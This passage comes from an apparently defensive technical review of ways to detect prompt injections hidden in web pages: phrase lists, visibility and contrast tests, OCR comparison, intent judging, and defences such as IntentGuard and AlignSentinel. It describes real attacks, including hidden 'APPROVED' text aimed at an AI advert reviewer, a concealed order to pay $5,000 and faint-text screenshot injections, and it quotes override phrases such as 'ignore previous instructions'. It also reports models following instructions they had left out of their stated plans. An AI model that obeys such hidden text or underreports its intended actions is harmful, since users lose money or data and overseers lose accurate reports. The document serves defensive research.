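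The defender could respond by adding more phrases, which takes little extra computing time with the Aho–Corasick algorithm. The main drawback is more false alarms. "Authoritative source of information" also describes encyclopaedias, government departments and medical websites, so searching for it would match many harmless pages. An attacker who avoids the stock phrases can use any ordinary English wording, and the more ordinary the wording, the more harmless pages will contain it.

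Some additions to the search would produce fewer false matches. Sewani found one injection between labels announcing a system override, and another containing a string that imitated an internal control code of the AI company Anthropic. Such markers rarely appear in ordinary prose, though security articles do quote them. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that similar markers, such as a label for the start of an administrator's session, could extend the search, but have not tested them as detectors. Attackers can also leave out these markers as easily as they can avoid stock phrases.

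Attackers can easily find out which wordings to avoid. Khodayari and colleagues published the text of their injections, without the addresses, so that developers could test their systems. An attacker can use the same file to check that a new wording resembles nothing in it. Ye and colleagues suspect that models resist mainly the attacks they have memorised. If so, a phrase list mostly catches attacks that the model would have resisted anyway, and misses the ones that are more likely to work.

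## Testing whether a person can see the text

A search for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" flags both a security tutorial that quotes it and a page that uses it against a model. The two pages usually display the phrase differently, because a tutorial writer wants people to read it, whereas an attacker whose page also has human visitors has good reason to hide it from them. Visibility assessment looks for this difference by checking whether a person can see the text. The test depends on how the browser draws the text, so it works for any wording in any language, but the detector still has to choose which text to test.

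### The steps of the test

Khodayari and colleagues assessed the visibility of the 15,387 injections they had confirmed. They first classified injections in headers, comments, structured data and metadata as hidden, because browsers never draw these on the page. This settled 10,779 cases, or about 70 per cent, without opening those pages in a browser. Page titles are an exception because browsers show them on the tab, but only eight injections were in titles.

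The researchers needed a browser to test the other 4,608 injections, which were in ordinary HTML elements. Their program opened each page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, and looked for the injected text in the document object model (DOM), the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page. It then examined the element containing the text and counted the text as hidden if any condition in the table held.

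| What the program checked | Hidden if | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display rules | The style is display:none or visibility:hidden | 281 | 18 |
| Size of the element | Width or height is 1 pixel or less | 851 | 27 |
| Clipping | A clipping rule cuts the text away | 108 | 9 |
| Font size | 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | 11 |
| Contrast with the background | The ratio is below 4.5 | 2,397 | 54 |
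| Opacity | 0, which is fully transparent | 20 | 3 |
| Position off the page | A large negative offset or indent | 20 | 5 |
| Position in the window | Outside the viewport | 1,802 | 131 |
| Covering | Another element lies on top | 1,860 | 37 |
| Stacking order | The element sits behind the page's other layers | 29 | 3 |

These conditions overlap heavily. Their counts add up to 8,726 across 2,703 hidden injections, an average of more than three conditions per injection. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text covered by another element.

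A program that reads only the element's own style will miss text hidden by a parent element. If a box has an opacity of 0, a paragraph inside it still has an opacity of 1 in the browser's records, though the browser draws neither. A box of zero height can also hide a paragraph that keeps its full size. The program therefore has to check every element that encloses the text. Tests for exact values are also easy to evade, because text with an opacity of 0.01 is just as invisible but a test for 0 misses it.

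Tests can also mistake visible text for hidden text. To test for covering, a program checks which element is on top at the text's position. On a first visit, that may be a cookie banner, which a visitor would close before reading. Many shops also lay a transparent link over each product so that a click anywhere opens it, but people can still read everything under the link.

### Contrast and the grey that people can read

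The contrast limit of 4.5 comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the international standard for making sites usable by people with disabilities. The standard formula compares the luminance, or lightness, of the text and the background in four steps:

1. Divide the red, green and blue values of each colour, which run from 0 to 255, by 255. Call each result c.
2. Convert each c to linear light. If c is 0.04045 or less, divide it by 12.92. Otherwise calculate ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.
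3. Combine the three results into the luminance, L = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B.
4. Calculate the ratio (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the lighter colour.

The ratio runs from 1 for identical colours to 21 for black on white. Grey text (#777777) on a white page, for example, has a ratio of 4.48. The grey's red, green and blue values are all 119, so c is 0.467 for each, and step 2 gives 0.1845. The weights in step 3 add up to 1, so the luminance is also 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or 4.48.

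Grey text (#777777) on a white background has a contrast ratio of 4.48. This is below 4.5, so the study's rule counts the text as hidden. Most people can read it easily, and many sites use similar greys for dates and captions. The next darker grey, #767676, scores 4.54 and counts as visible, though hardly anyone could tell the two apart. White text on white scores 1, and nearly white text (#FEFEFE) scores 1.01.

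WCAG's limit sets a level of contrast that should also work for people with weak sight, whereas a detector needs to determine whether ordinary readers would miss the text altogether. WCAG itself accepts a ratio of 3 for large text. A detector could use a much lower limit, such as 1.5, and still catch white text on a white background, but someone would need to test that limit on human readers. Khodayari and colleagues did not report how their results would change with another limit.

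A contrast limit of 4.5 also flags much of the ordinary web. Only 31 per cent of mobile sites meet the minimum contrast requirements, according to *Accessibility*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 Web Almanac. In 2025, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found low-contrast text on 79 per cent of the home pages of the million most popular websites, according to *Why WebAIM's report only found 6 issues on a million pages* (2026). WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility* reports that home pages had an average of 56.1 accessibility errors of all kinds the next year, up from 51, so there is little reason to think the web has since become easier to read.

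A page fails these surveys if a single passage has too little contrast, so the share of text that fails is much smaller than the share of pages. A detector that looks for low contrast anywhere on a page would flag most of the home pages in WebAIM's survey. One that checks only text it already suspects would wrongly flag fewer harmless pages.

The formula also needs the background colour, which isn't always simple to find. If a white caption lies over a dark photograph, its element often has no background colour of its own. A program that then uses the white of the page behind the photograph will calculate a contrast ratio of 1 for readable text. Some pages also change colour with the visitor's settings, so text may be visible in one mode and hidden in another. HTTP Archive found rules for light and dark mode on about 13 per cent of pages. Taking the colours from an image of the finished page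 solves the photograph problem, but the detector still has to test both modes.

### Text further down the page

The viewport is the part of a page that shows in the browser window at one time. Text below the viewport when the page opens, such as the last paragraph of a long news article, is not hidden, because the visitor can scroll down to it.

Khodayari and colleagues compared each element's position with the viewport, but they don't give a window size or mention scrolling. If the program didn't scroll down, the rule counted ordinary text as hidden if it was far enough down the page. This could matter because, of the 139 hosts in the table with hidden injections, 131 had at least one injection outside the viewport. Low contrast, the next most common condition, occurred on 54 hosts.

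A better test is whether the visitor could ever bring the text into view. On a page that reads from left to right, a browser lets people scroll down and to the right, but not above the top edge or beyond the left one. A visitor therefore can't reach text placed 9,999 pixels to the left, but can scroll to text 9,999 pixels down a long page. The detector should scroll to each passage before running the other checks. This also helps with the covering test, because the browser returns no element for a point outside the viewport.

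### How much text was hidden

When Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in HTML elements were gone, and another 86 were on pages that they couldn't load. Of the remaining 2,939, the program classified 2,703 as hidden and 236, or about 8 per cent, as visible. The paper gives 5.1 per cent because it divides by all 4,608, including those the program couldn't test.

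The counts for each condition show roughly how much the disputed limits matter. Of the 2,703 hidden injections, 2,397 failed the contrast test, so at most 306 counted as hidden only because of the viewport. If all 306 were really visible, the visible share would rise from 8 to 18 per cent.

Setting aside the contrast test as well makes the result less certain. Another element covered 1,860 of the injections, so at most 843 depended on contrast and the viewport alone. If people could read all 843, the visible share would be 37 per cent, and most injections would still be hidden, provided the covering test was sound. The true visible share is probably much lower, because many of the 843 will have been white on white or failed another test.

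The 1,583 missing injections may also have lowered the visible share. According to the paper, they disappeared for reasons including closed job listings, changed forms and removed content. A job applicant might well have seen an instruction in an advert, whereas a hidden line in a site's template can survive for years because nobody notices it. The paper can't show whether this happened, since it tested visibility only once.

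Repetition within sites has a similar effect. There were more than 11 hidden injections for every visible one, but the hidden ones were on 139 hosts and the visible ones on 34, a ratio of about four to one. An operator should count injections to estimate what share of text a filter would catch, but the number of hosts is a better guide to how often site owners choose to hide their instructions.

Of the 236 visible injections, 69 per cent were at the top left of the page's header area, and almost none were in footers or sidebars. This may partly be another effect of the viewport rule, which would count text in the footer of any long page as hidden.

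### Why Unit 42 found more visible text

Unit 42 found very different results in its telemetry. Visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8 per cent, followed by HTML attributes (19.8 per cent) and text suppressed by style rules (16.9 per cent). Tiny text, text in the background colour and text positioned off the screen together made up 14.9 per cent.

Part of the difference comes from the categories. Unit 42 divides hidden text among several methods, and those listed here add up to 51.6 per cent, so hidden text was still more common than visible text. But a fairer comparison widens the gap between the two studies. The 8 per cent figure from Khodayari and colleagues mainly concerns text in the body of page elements, so text in attributes should be excluded from Unit 42's figures. Visible text then makes up 54 per cent of the remaining cases that Unit 42 assigned to a named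 method, and would still make up 47 per cent if every case in its "others" category were also hidden text in an element.

The two groups probably used different definitions of visible. Unit 42 doesn't explain how it decided that text was visible, and two of its visible examples were in page footers. One was on a site that impersonated a betting company and presented itself to AI systems as the only trusted source. Unit 42 says visitors typically overlook the footer, but counts the text as visible because anyone who scrolls down can see it. The other study's viewport rule could have counted the same footer as hidden.

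The studies also looked for different texts. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which would look odd to a visitor, so an author has more reason to hide them. A sentence recommending a betting site as the only official one reads like ordinary advertising, so its author can leave it visible. The search would miss that sentence if it contained none of the listed phrases. Unit 42 found that most attempts used social engineering, which fits this explanation, but it published neither its search method nor the number of cases.

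Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of a public web archive, while Unit 42 used a security company's records, so their samples may contain different kinds of site. Neither gives a reliable share for the web as a whole, and averaging them would be a mistake. It would be more useful to run the same visibility program on both collections.

A detector that examines only hidden text would have missed at least 236 injections in the first collection, or 8 per cent of those in HTML elements that could be tested, and perhaps 38 per cent of all the cases in Unit 42's. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib reported in October 2025 that Fellou, a browser with a built-in AI agent, had some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted. Text on an attacker's page could redirect the agent even if the user had only asked it to open the page.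 Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser, and they give no success rate, so their report is evidence that the attack can work but little evidence of how often it would.

### Twenty-four attempts on one page

The scam advertisement that Unit 42 found at reviewerpress shows that one author may combine many ways of hiding text. Human visitors saw an advert for "military glasses" with a false discount and invented comments. Clicking on the discount revealed a button that led to a shop. The hidden text was meant for an AI system that checks adverts before a platform accepts them. The scammer repeated the word "APPROVED" in it and claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advert.

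The page made 24 attempts to deliver this message, using methods that its code labelled as numbered layers. The first layer set the font size to 0. Others used transparent text, white text on white, elements that style rules removed from display, and text 9,999 pixels beyond the top and left edges. The checks in the table would catch all of these. Another attempt cut off the text by putting it in a container with no height, and a program would catch that only if it also examined the parent element. Text in an attribute counts as hidden from the start, but text that a script draws as pixels has no element to examine.

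Some attempts also disguised their wording by using Cyrillic letters, inserting invisible characters or splitting commands between elements. A detector that tests visibility only for text found by a phrase search might miss them. It could instead list every hidden passage on the page, whatever the wording, and pass the list to another detector. This finds more attempts, but it also means examining a good deal of harmless text.

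Whether so much repetition helps the attacker depends on how the detector responds. Suppose a filter has a 90 per cent chance of finding each hidden instruction, and its failures are independent. On a page with 24 instructions, it will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to block the page. If it instead deletes what it finds and passes on the rest, it will remove all 24 in only 8 per cent of cases. Real failures would not be independent, since two instructions hidden in the same way tend to be missed together, but blocking remains much safer than deletion on such a page.

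Unit 42 believes this is the first reported real-world page that tries to get past an AI advert reviewer in this way. The page is good evidence of a determined attempt, but Unit 42 is not aware of any confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed reviewer. A reviewer that examined a screenshot of the page could have rejected the advert for its false discount without reading any of the hidden text.

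### Harmless reasons for hiding text

Web developers hide text on almost every modern site, usually to help the visitor. The entries in a closed menu are already in the page's code, and a list of frequently asked questions may hide each answer until someone clicks on the question. A magnifying glass icon often has the hidden label "search" for people who use a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud. Search engines and link previews depend on metadata that visitors never see. HTTP Archive found that about 98 per cent of sites have at least a title, the simplest kind of metadata.

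The style rules alone can't distinguish a helpful label from an injection, because accessibility code can use the same styling as an attack. Developers often hide screen-reader text visually by shrinking its element to one pixel by one pixel and clipping the contents, because many screen readers skip text with display:none. This meets two of the study's conditions, and the injection that appeared on 11 domains used the same combination.

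Skip links, which let keyboard users jump past the menu to the main text, are another example. Designers usually keep them off the screen until the visitor presses the Tab key. HTTP Archive detected skip links on about 24 per cent of pages and says the true share may be higher. A detector that reported all off-screen text would therefore flag many pages for this feature alone, often on the sites that had taken the most care over accessibility.

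Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility may be a useful signal for detection. They found that most injections are hidden, but invisibility must also be rare in harmless text to be useful. They rejected 15,819 of their phrase matches as harmless but did not publish how many of those were hidden. If 90 per cent of real injections and 10 per cent of rejected matches were hidden, checking visibility would be very useful for sorting the matches. If 80 per cent of rejected matches were hidden instead, it would add little.

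The first case seems closer to the truth for ordinary page text, since most tutorials show their examples to the reader. But the researchers' review may have exaggerated the difference. They prioritised matches hidden by display rules, tiny fonts or low contrast, and knowing that a text was hidden may have made them more likely to judge it an injection.

Even hidden text that plainly addresses an AI system can have a protective purpose. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a paper with a hidden request that any AI reviewer include the phrase "methodically considered" in its review. The request was meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules by passing the work to a model. It had to be hidden because a reviewer who saw it could delete the phrase from the review. Visibility is therefore more useful as evidence to combine with other evidence than as a verdict.

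### Comparing the code with the picture

A list of hiding methods has the same weakness as a list of phrases, because an attacker can look for a method not on it. For example, a malicious font can display the code for a letter as a blank space or a different letter. Text in this font has a normal size, good contrast and nothing on top of it, so it passes every check in the table, but the visitor can't read the words that the model receives.

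Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, avoids the list by comparing two versions of the same text. His tool, PhantomLint, works on web pages and PDF files in five steps:

1. It divides the document into short blocks of text.
2. It looks in each block for passages similar in meaning to ten sample phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions" and "recommend accepting this paper".
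3. For a suspicious block, it draws the document as an image and cuts out the area that the block occupies.
4. It reads the words in this area with optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text.
5. It reports a suspicious passage if words from it are missing in the OCR result.

The small area in step 3 matters when a page shows a phrase in one place and hides it in another. If the tool read the whole page at once, it would find the visible copy and miss that the other one is hidden.

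PhantomLint can detect hidden text without identifying how it was hidden. Murray made 26 test documents using nine kinds of hiding, including malicious fonts, and the tool found the hidden text in all of them. He then collected 119 real documents containing instructions for AI systems, which were hidden in 113 documents and visible in 6. The tool flagged all 113 and none of the 6.

Murray found many of the documents by searching Google for phrases very close to those in PhantomLint's own list, so this perfect score mainly shows that the tool recognises hidden text when the wording is familiar. A paraphrased instruction might fail at step 2, and the tool would then never compare it with the image.

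Murray measured false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML, a large machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three, all wrongly, which gives a false positive rate of 0.092 per cent. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high. All the papers were PDFs, which, unlike many web pages, have no closed menus or cookie banners. His collection of real documents included two web pages with visible instructions, far too few to estimate a rate for the web.

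The false-alarm rate is also low partly because the tool reports text only if it is both suspicious and missing from the image, so the rate doesn't measure how often the image comparison alone would be wrong. OCR mistakes caused all three false alarms. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet and the third involved very small print, both of which are common on the web.

Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden instructions in some accepted submissions, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them from the final versions, or the tool may have missed them. He doesn't determine which, so the experiment measures false alarms but gives no estimate of recall.

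PhantomLint is also slow. On a 2021 laptop, it took an average of 44 seconds for each of the 119 real documents and 68 seconds for each conference paper. That is too slow for a whole web archive. But at 44 seconds a page, one laptop could check the 31,206 phrase matches found by Khodayari and colleagues in about 16 days, even if it reopened the page for every match. That would be acceptable for a crawler, but a person using a browser assistant would not wait 44 seconds for a page to be checked.

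### Faint text that a model can read

OCR can also be better than people at reading faint text. Murray found that his OCR program could read #FEFEFE on white, which no visitor would notice. The comparison then shows no missing words, so the text counts as visible. He therefore blurs low-contrast areas of the image before running OCR, so that faint letters disappear and stronger ones remain. The strength of the blur now determines what counts as visible, a choice the method had seemed to avoid. The paper reports no test of the blur strength against human readers.

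The ability to read text in images can also expose an AI system to attack. Perplexity's Comet browser lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in an image as faint light blue text on a yellow background. A person could hardly see the text, but Comet extracted it and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. Chaikin and Sahib could not tell whether Comet used OCR or another method because its code is not public. They reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October.

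None of the checks on page elements would find this text, because the browser has a single normal-sized, fully visible element for the picture, and the words exist only as pixels inside it. PhantomLint's comparison would also miss them, because it looks for words that are in the document's text but not in the image, and this is the reverse.

Murray's blur suggests a test for such cases, although he did not propose it for this purpose. A detector could read the screenshot before and after blurring it, then examine the words that disappear. Small but readable print would disappear too, so the detector would need to adjust the blur to the size of the letters. It should also use the same image the assistant receives, because shrinking or compressing a screenshot can change which faint words a model can read.

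## Judging what a text is meant to make an AI system do

A hidden label for blind visitors and a hidden order to an AI agent can give exactly the same result in a visibility test. To tell them apart, a detector has to work out what the author wanted the reader to do. Unit 42 recommends this kind of intent analysis but doesn't set out a procedure. One workable approach is to split the judgement into six smaller questions, which a person or a classifier can answer one at a time:

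1. Is the author addressing an AI system, or only quoting or describing such a text?
2. What action does the author ask for?
3. Does the author claim authority they lack, for example by posing as the system's developer?
4. Does the text fit the rest of the page?
5. Does it serve the task that the user gave the AI system?
6. What would happen if the system obeyed?

Khodayari and colleagues used a version of the first question as the final test of their phrase matches, asking whether the text functioned as an instruction to an automated system or merely described, quoted or explained one.

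### Four texts

The table applies the questions to four texts, supposing that the user has asked an assistant to summarise the page.

| | Security article quoting an attack | Hidden order to send $5,000 | Notice against AI training | Unit 42's note to AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to an AI system? | No, the quotation is for human readers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action requested | None by the article's author | Open a PayPal link and pay | Keep the page out of training data | Ignore the quoted commands, the text in images and the listed links |
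| Authority the author lacks? | No | Yes, only the user can approve a payment | No, if it covers only the owner's own text | No |
| Fits the page? | Yes | No | Yes, like a copyright line | Yes |
| Serves the summary? | Yes, as subject matter | No | Makes no difference | Mostly |
| If the system obeys | It carries out the quoted attack | The user loses $5,000 | The summary stays the same | The summary leaves out text in images |

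The order to send money is the easiest case to judge. Unit 42 found it on two websites, where CSS hid it from human visitors, so it was meant for an AI system. The wording alone would not show this, because instructions to visit a link, pay and confirm could equally be aimed at a person.

A security article that quotes a prompt injection shows a weakness in judging intent. Its author means no harm, but an LLM may still follow the quoted command, because quotation marks don't stop it from treating a sentence as an instruction. A detector can therefore be right about the author's intent and still clear a page that may be unsafe for an LLM to read.

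That risk is presumably why Unit 42 put a note at the top of its own article. The note helps an assistant that is writing a summary, but its request not to read text in images would conflict with what the user wants if a security analyst asked an agent to transcribe the article's screenshots. An attacker could also copy such a note to make a detector mistake real commands further down for teaching material. The detector should treat the note as a claim by the page's author and still examine every command below it.

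Notices against training also vary. One in Khodayari and colleagues' collection reads only "Do not train on this content". Another tells models to return random numbers, then states that anyone who trains on the site gives all their intellectual property to the public, though a web page can hardly force such a transfer.

Whether a text has authority also depends on who wrote it. A shop's owner can set terms for its website, but a stranger who leaves a review there cannot. Google lists user reviews among the places where injections can appear. In the Common Crawl, Censys and Shodan data, site operators introduced 79.9 per cent of the injections. Third parties whose material a site hosts, such as employers posting job adverts, accounted for 20.1 per cent, and comments and similar contributions for 1.4 per cent. A detector therefore can't assume that text from the site's owner is safe.

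### Asking an LLM to read the passage

An LLM can answer these questions even for wordings that no phrase list contains, but its answers depend heavily on the developer's prompt. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reproduces a prompt that has the model answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The prompt defines a text as unsafe if it contains instructions, which, taken literally, would include every recipe.

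*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) asks the model a narrower question, whether the text tries to override or redirect the original task, and gives it separate criteria for answering true and false. Ordinary content and legitimate input count as false, so a recipe passes. However, the answer depends on the task. A notice against training tries to redirect a crawler that is collecting training data, but not an assistant that is writing a summary.

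A judge that uses the passage's context could work in five steps:

1. Cut out the passage with its surroundings. Khodayari and colleagues kept a window of 1,000 characters around each match.
2. Add facts that the words alone don't supply, such as the type of element, whether a visitor can see it, the page's topic and, if the detector has it, the user's request.
3. Ask each question separately, with a criterion for every permitted answer.
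4. Let an ordinary program turn the answers into a decision. For example, it might block any text that asks an AI system for a payment the user did not request.
5. Send unclear cases to a person.

The window matters because a heading such as "Examples of attacks" may lie just outside it. Khodayari and colleagues judged the passages by hand, so their results don't measure how accurate an LLM would be. Google's researchers used Gemini to make this kind of judgement.

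An LLM can also judge a text by its wording rather than its intent, for example by reacting to the word "ignore" however the author uses it. Such a judge works like a phrase list but costs more to run. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) tested whether particular trigger words biased the verdicts of LLMs used as yes-or-no judges.

A developer can answer the last of the six questions by giving the page to the protected model in an isolated test and observing what it does. The developer then needs a rule for deciding whether the model obeyed the injection. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), an LLM made two independent comparisons of each response with the behaviour that the injection requested. A response that quoted, described, translated or warned about the injection did not count as a successful attack. Without this rule, an accurate summary of a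 security article would look like obedience. The test can still miss injections, because a model that resists an instruction in one run may follow it in another, or when the user makes a different request.

### Entailment scoring

Entailment scoring needs only a small language model to estimate whether one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For an injection, the premise is the text from the page and the hypothesis is a sentence such as "The prompt forces inclusion of specific phrases".

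The model gives each pair three scores, for entailment, contradiction and neither, and a formula turns these into probabilities. With scores of 3 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 1 for neither, the probability of entailment is e³ / (e³ + e⁰ + e¹), or 0.84. Some programs leave out the score for neither, which would raise the probability to 0.95, so an acceptance limit is hard to interpret without knowing the formula.

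Khodayari and colleagues grouped similarly worded injections into 363 templates and used the model bart-large-mnli to label the techniques in them. They wrote eight hypotheses, accepted a label when its probability was above 0.7, and then reviewed every accepted label by hand.

| Technique | Templates the model accepted | Templates confirmed by hand | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding earlier instructions | 360 | 360 | 100% |
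| Removing restrictions ("jailbreak") | 289 | 185 | 64% |
| Pressure from urgency or authority | 86 | 72 | 84% |
| Asking the model to play a role | 54 | 49 | 91% |
| Addressing only AI systems ("if you are an AI") | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| Restricting the output's format, language or style | 51 | 35 | 69% |
| Forcing specific phrases into the output | 45 | 45 | 100% |
| Changing the model's identity | 13 | 13 | 100% |

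The reviewers confirmed 812 of the 951 labels, or 85 per cent, but most of the errors involved a few techniques. Without the manual review, the study would have reported jailbreak wording in 80 per cent of the templates instead of 51 per cent. The model probably labelled too many templates as jailbreaks because telling a system to ignore its instructions sounds like removing its restrictions. The model had a perfect result for overriding instructions, but nearly every template used this technique, so a program that always answered yes would have done almost as well.

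The review covered only labels the model had assigned, so it doesn't show how many the model missed. The researchers also didn't use entailment to separate attacks from harmless text, because they had already confirmed that every text was an injection. A security article that quotes an order to send money might score highly on the hypothesis "The text asks for a payment". The hypothesis would need to mention the author's purpose, and someone would have to test whether a small model can distinguish quoting an order from giving one.

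### Grouping texts by meaning

Khodayari and colleagues labelled the aims of the injections by grouping texts with similar meanings and having people name each group. They did not start from a fixed list of aims, because it might have omitted something site owners were doing.

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 first turned each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then scaled the numbers in each list so that their squares add up to 1. The distance between two texts with scaled embeddings a and b is 1 − a·b, where a·b is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For example, if a is (0.6, 0.8) and b is (0.8, 0.6), a·b is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04.

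The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then grouped texts that lay within a distance of 0.4 of one another. DBSCAN works without a preset number of groups, but it can link texts in chains. If one text lies 0.35 from a second, and the second lies 0.35 from a third, all three can end up in the same group even if the first and third have little in common.

Texts with similar meanings can also have different aims. "Do not train on this page" and "train only on this page" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close although their aims are opposite. This is one reason to have people label the groups. Two researchers reviewed the groups independently, gave a group several labels where necessary, and checked 200 random samples from each other's share of the work. They settled disagreements by discussion but do not report how often they disagreed.

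Grouping suits a crawler with a large collection of pages better than a browser tool with a single page. The browser tool can still use embeddings to measure how close a new text is to known injections. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) includes this method among the most widely used. The method can catch some paraphrases that a phrase list misses, but it also causes the false alarms that intent analysis was supposed to remove, because an article about prompt injection is close in meaning to a prompt injection.

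### Comparing the text with the user's request

These methods can be used to answer the fifth question only if the detector has access to the user's request, which usually means it has to run in the browser or in the agent itself. The request can settle cases that are unclear from the page alone. For example, "Email the finished form to this address" is suspicious if the user asked for a summary, but useful if the user asked for help with an application.

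*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) defines an injection as text that specifies a task different from the one the user set. A defence must therefore make the attacker's task fail while still allowing the user's to succeed. An agent that refuses to read any suspicious page stops the attack without completing the user's task.

IntentGuard is a defence that takes a different route to the same goal. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, argue that the presence of a malicious instruction matters less than whether the model is going to follow it. The intent in question is therefore the model's, as far as the model reports it, and no longer the author's. The defence has three steps:

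1. While the model reasons about its task, the software makes it list the instructions it plans to follow, once at the start and again at the end.
2. The software looks for the source of each instruction in the input. It slides a window along the text, half as long as the instruction, and measures how many words the two share. An overlap of 0.7 or more counts as a match.
3. If the source is untrusted, such as a web page, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again.

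Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard on two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Mind2Web, with two open models. They also tested PromptArmor, in which a separate LLM looks for injections in incoming text before the agent uses it. In the strongest attack, another LLM repeatedly rewrote the injection, using the target's responses to find a version that worked. The table gives the share of these attacks that succeeded.

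| Tasks and model | No defence | Separate LLM judge | IntentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 72.3% | 65.9% | 9.2% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-oss-20B | 73.1% | 67.1% | 10.4% |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-32B | 100% | 67.2% | 8.5% |
| Mind2Web, gpt-oss-20B | 72.6% | 66.1% | 10.9% |

IntentGuard raised no false alarms on the 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo or the 440 in Mind2Web. With samples of this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent on AgentDojo and 0.7 per cent on Mind2Web.

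The list of planned instructions is the weak point, because the model's account of its plans can't be relied on to be complete. Under attack, the model followed 10.9 per cent of all the instructions in the AgentDojo test without having listed them. It followed only 30.2 per cent in total, so the list omitted more than a third of the instructions the model followed. These figures include the users' own instructions as well as the attackers', so they don't show what share of attacks went unlisted.

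IntentGuard also treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious if the model plans to follow it, even if the instruction serves the user. A user who wants an agent to complete the to-do items in an email would have to mark the email as trusted, which Kang and colleagues consider the only secure way to support such tasks. Their position is defensible, but trusting the whole email also means trusting anything an attacker has added to it.

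*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the instructions in a text with the user's task. It gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar tool and receives the advice "simplify complex sentences", an outside instruction that helps with the task. Its detector therefore sorts text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the task, instructions that fit it, and text without relevant instructions.

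AlignSentinel bases its decision on attention, the numbers inside an LLM that determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It pairs each token in the outside text with each token in the user's request and collects the attention numbers for every pair from all the model's attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair yields 1,024 numbers. A small neural network processes each pair's numbers, averages the results across pairs and chooses a class. Instructions that conflict with the user's request tend to show weaker attention to it.

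To train and test the detector, Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write about 400 tool responses for each of 80 imaginary agents in eight fields. They trained it on eight agents in each field and tested it on the other two. The better version wrongly flagged almost no harmless text and missed at most 1 per cent of conflicting instructions in any field. Another table in the paper gives slightly higher averages for the same model, 1 per cent false alarms and 2 per cent missed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

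These results are excellent, but the examples may have been easy. A conventional yes-or-no classifier that Jia and colleagues retrained on the same data made no measurable errors in four of the eight fields, including the web. We can also learn little about long pages from the tests with tool responses. If a page has 10,000 words and the injection has 20, averaging over every pair could make the signal too weak to detect. When the researchers optimised injections to fool the detector, it missed slightly more of them, but those injections also succeeded much less often against the model.

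Even a perfect comparison with the user's task can miss an instruction that stays within that task. For example, a user might ask for the best coffee grinder while a hidden sentence tells the assistant to recommend one brand. Recommending a grinder is what the user asked for, so a detector has to infer that the user wanted an honest recommendation.

Chrome's User Alignment Critic compares the agent's actions, rather than the page's text, with the user's goal. The Hacker News' *Google Adds Layered Defenses to Chrome* (2025) describes it as a second model, isolated from malicious prompts, that evaluates the agent's proposed actions. According to Google Cloud, it receives only metadata about a proposed action and can veto the action if it doesn't match the user's goal. It could stop the $5,000 payment, but it may have no action to veto when a summary contains a dishonest recommendation.

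### Two ways to classify aims

Once a detector flags a text as an injection, its operator needs to know how urgently to respond. Unit 42 has little evidence about which attacks succeed, so it ranks attackers' aims by the harm that could result if an AI system followed the injected instructions.

| Severity | Kind of harm | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Wasted effort or poor output, with no lasting damage | Irrelevant output, blocking scrapers, printing a word millions of times |
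| Medium | Biased output outside financial matters | Favouring a job candidate, forcing good reviews, making an assistant refuse a page |
| High | Financial loss or the spread of scams | Unauthorised payments, promoting phishing sites, getting scam adverts approved |
| Critical | Damage to systems or exposure of secrets | Deleting data, leaking contact lists or system prompts, crashing servers |

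In its telemetry, irrelevant output was the most common aim at 28.6 per cent, followed by data destruction at 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation at 9.5 per cent. The scale is useful for sorting alerts, but it doesn't account for what the AI system reading the page can do. One case rated "critical" is a hidden comment telling the AI to delete its database. An assistant without access to a database can't obey, but an agent with access to a bank account could carry out the order to pay, which is rated only "high". Some companies publish their system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to a model, so it is also hard to see why leaking one should outrank the loss of $5,000.

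Khodayari and colleagues classified aims without ranking them.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting or degrading the system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override with no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting data | 13 | 10 |

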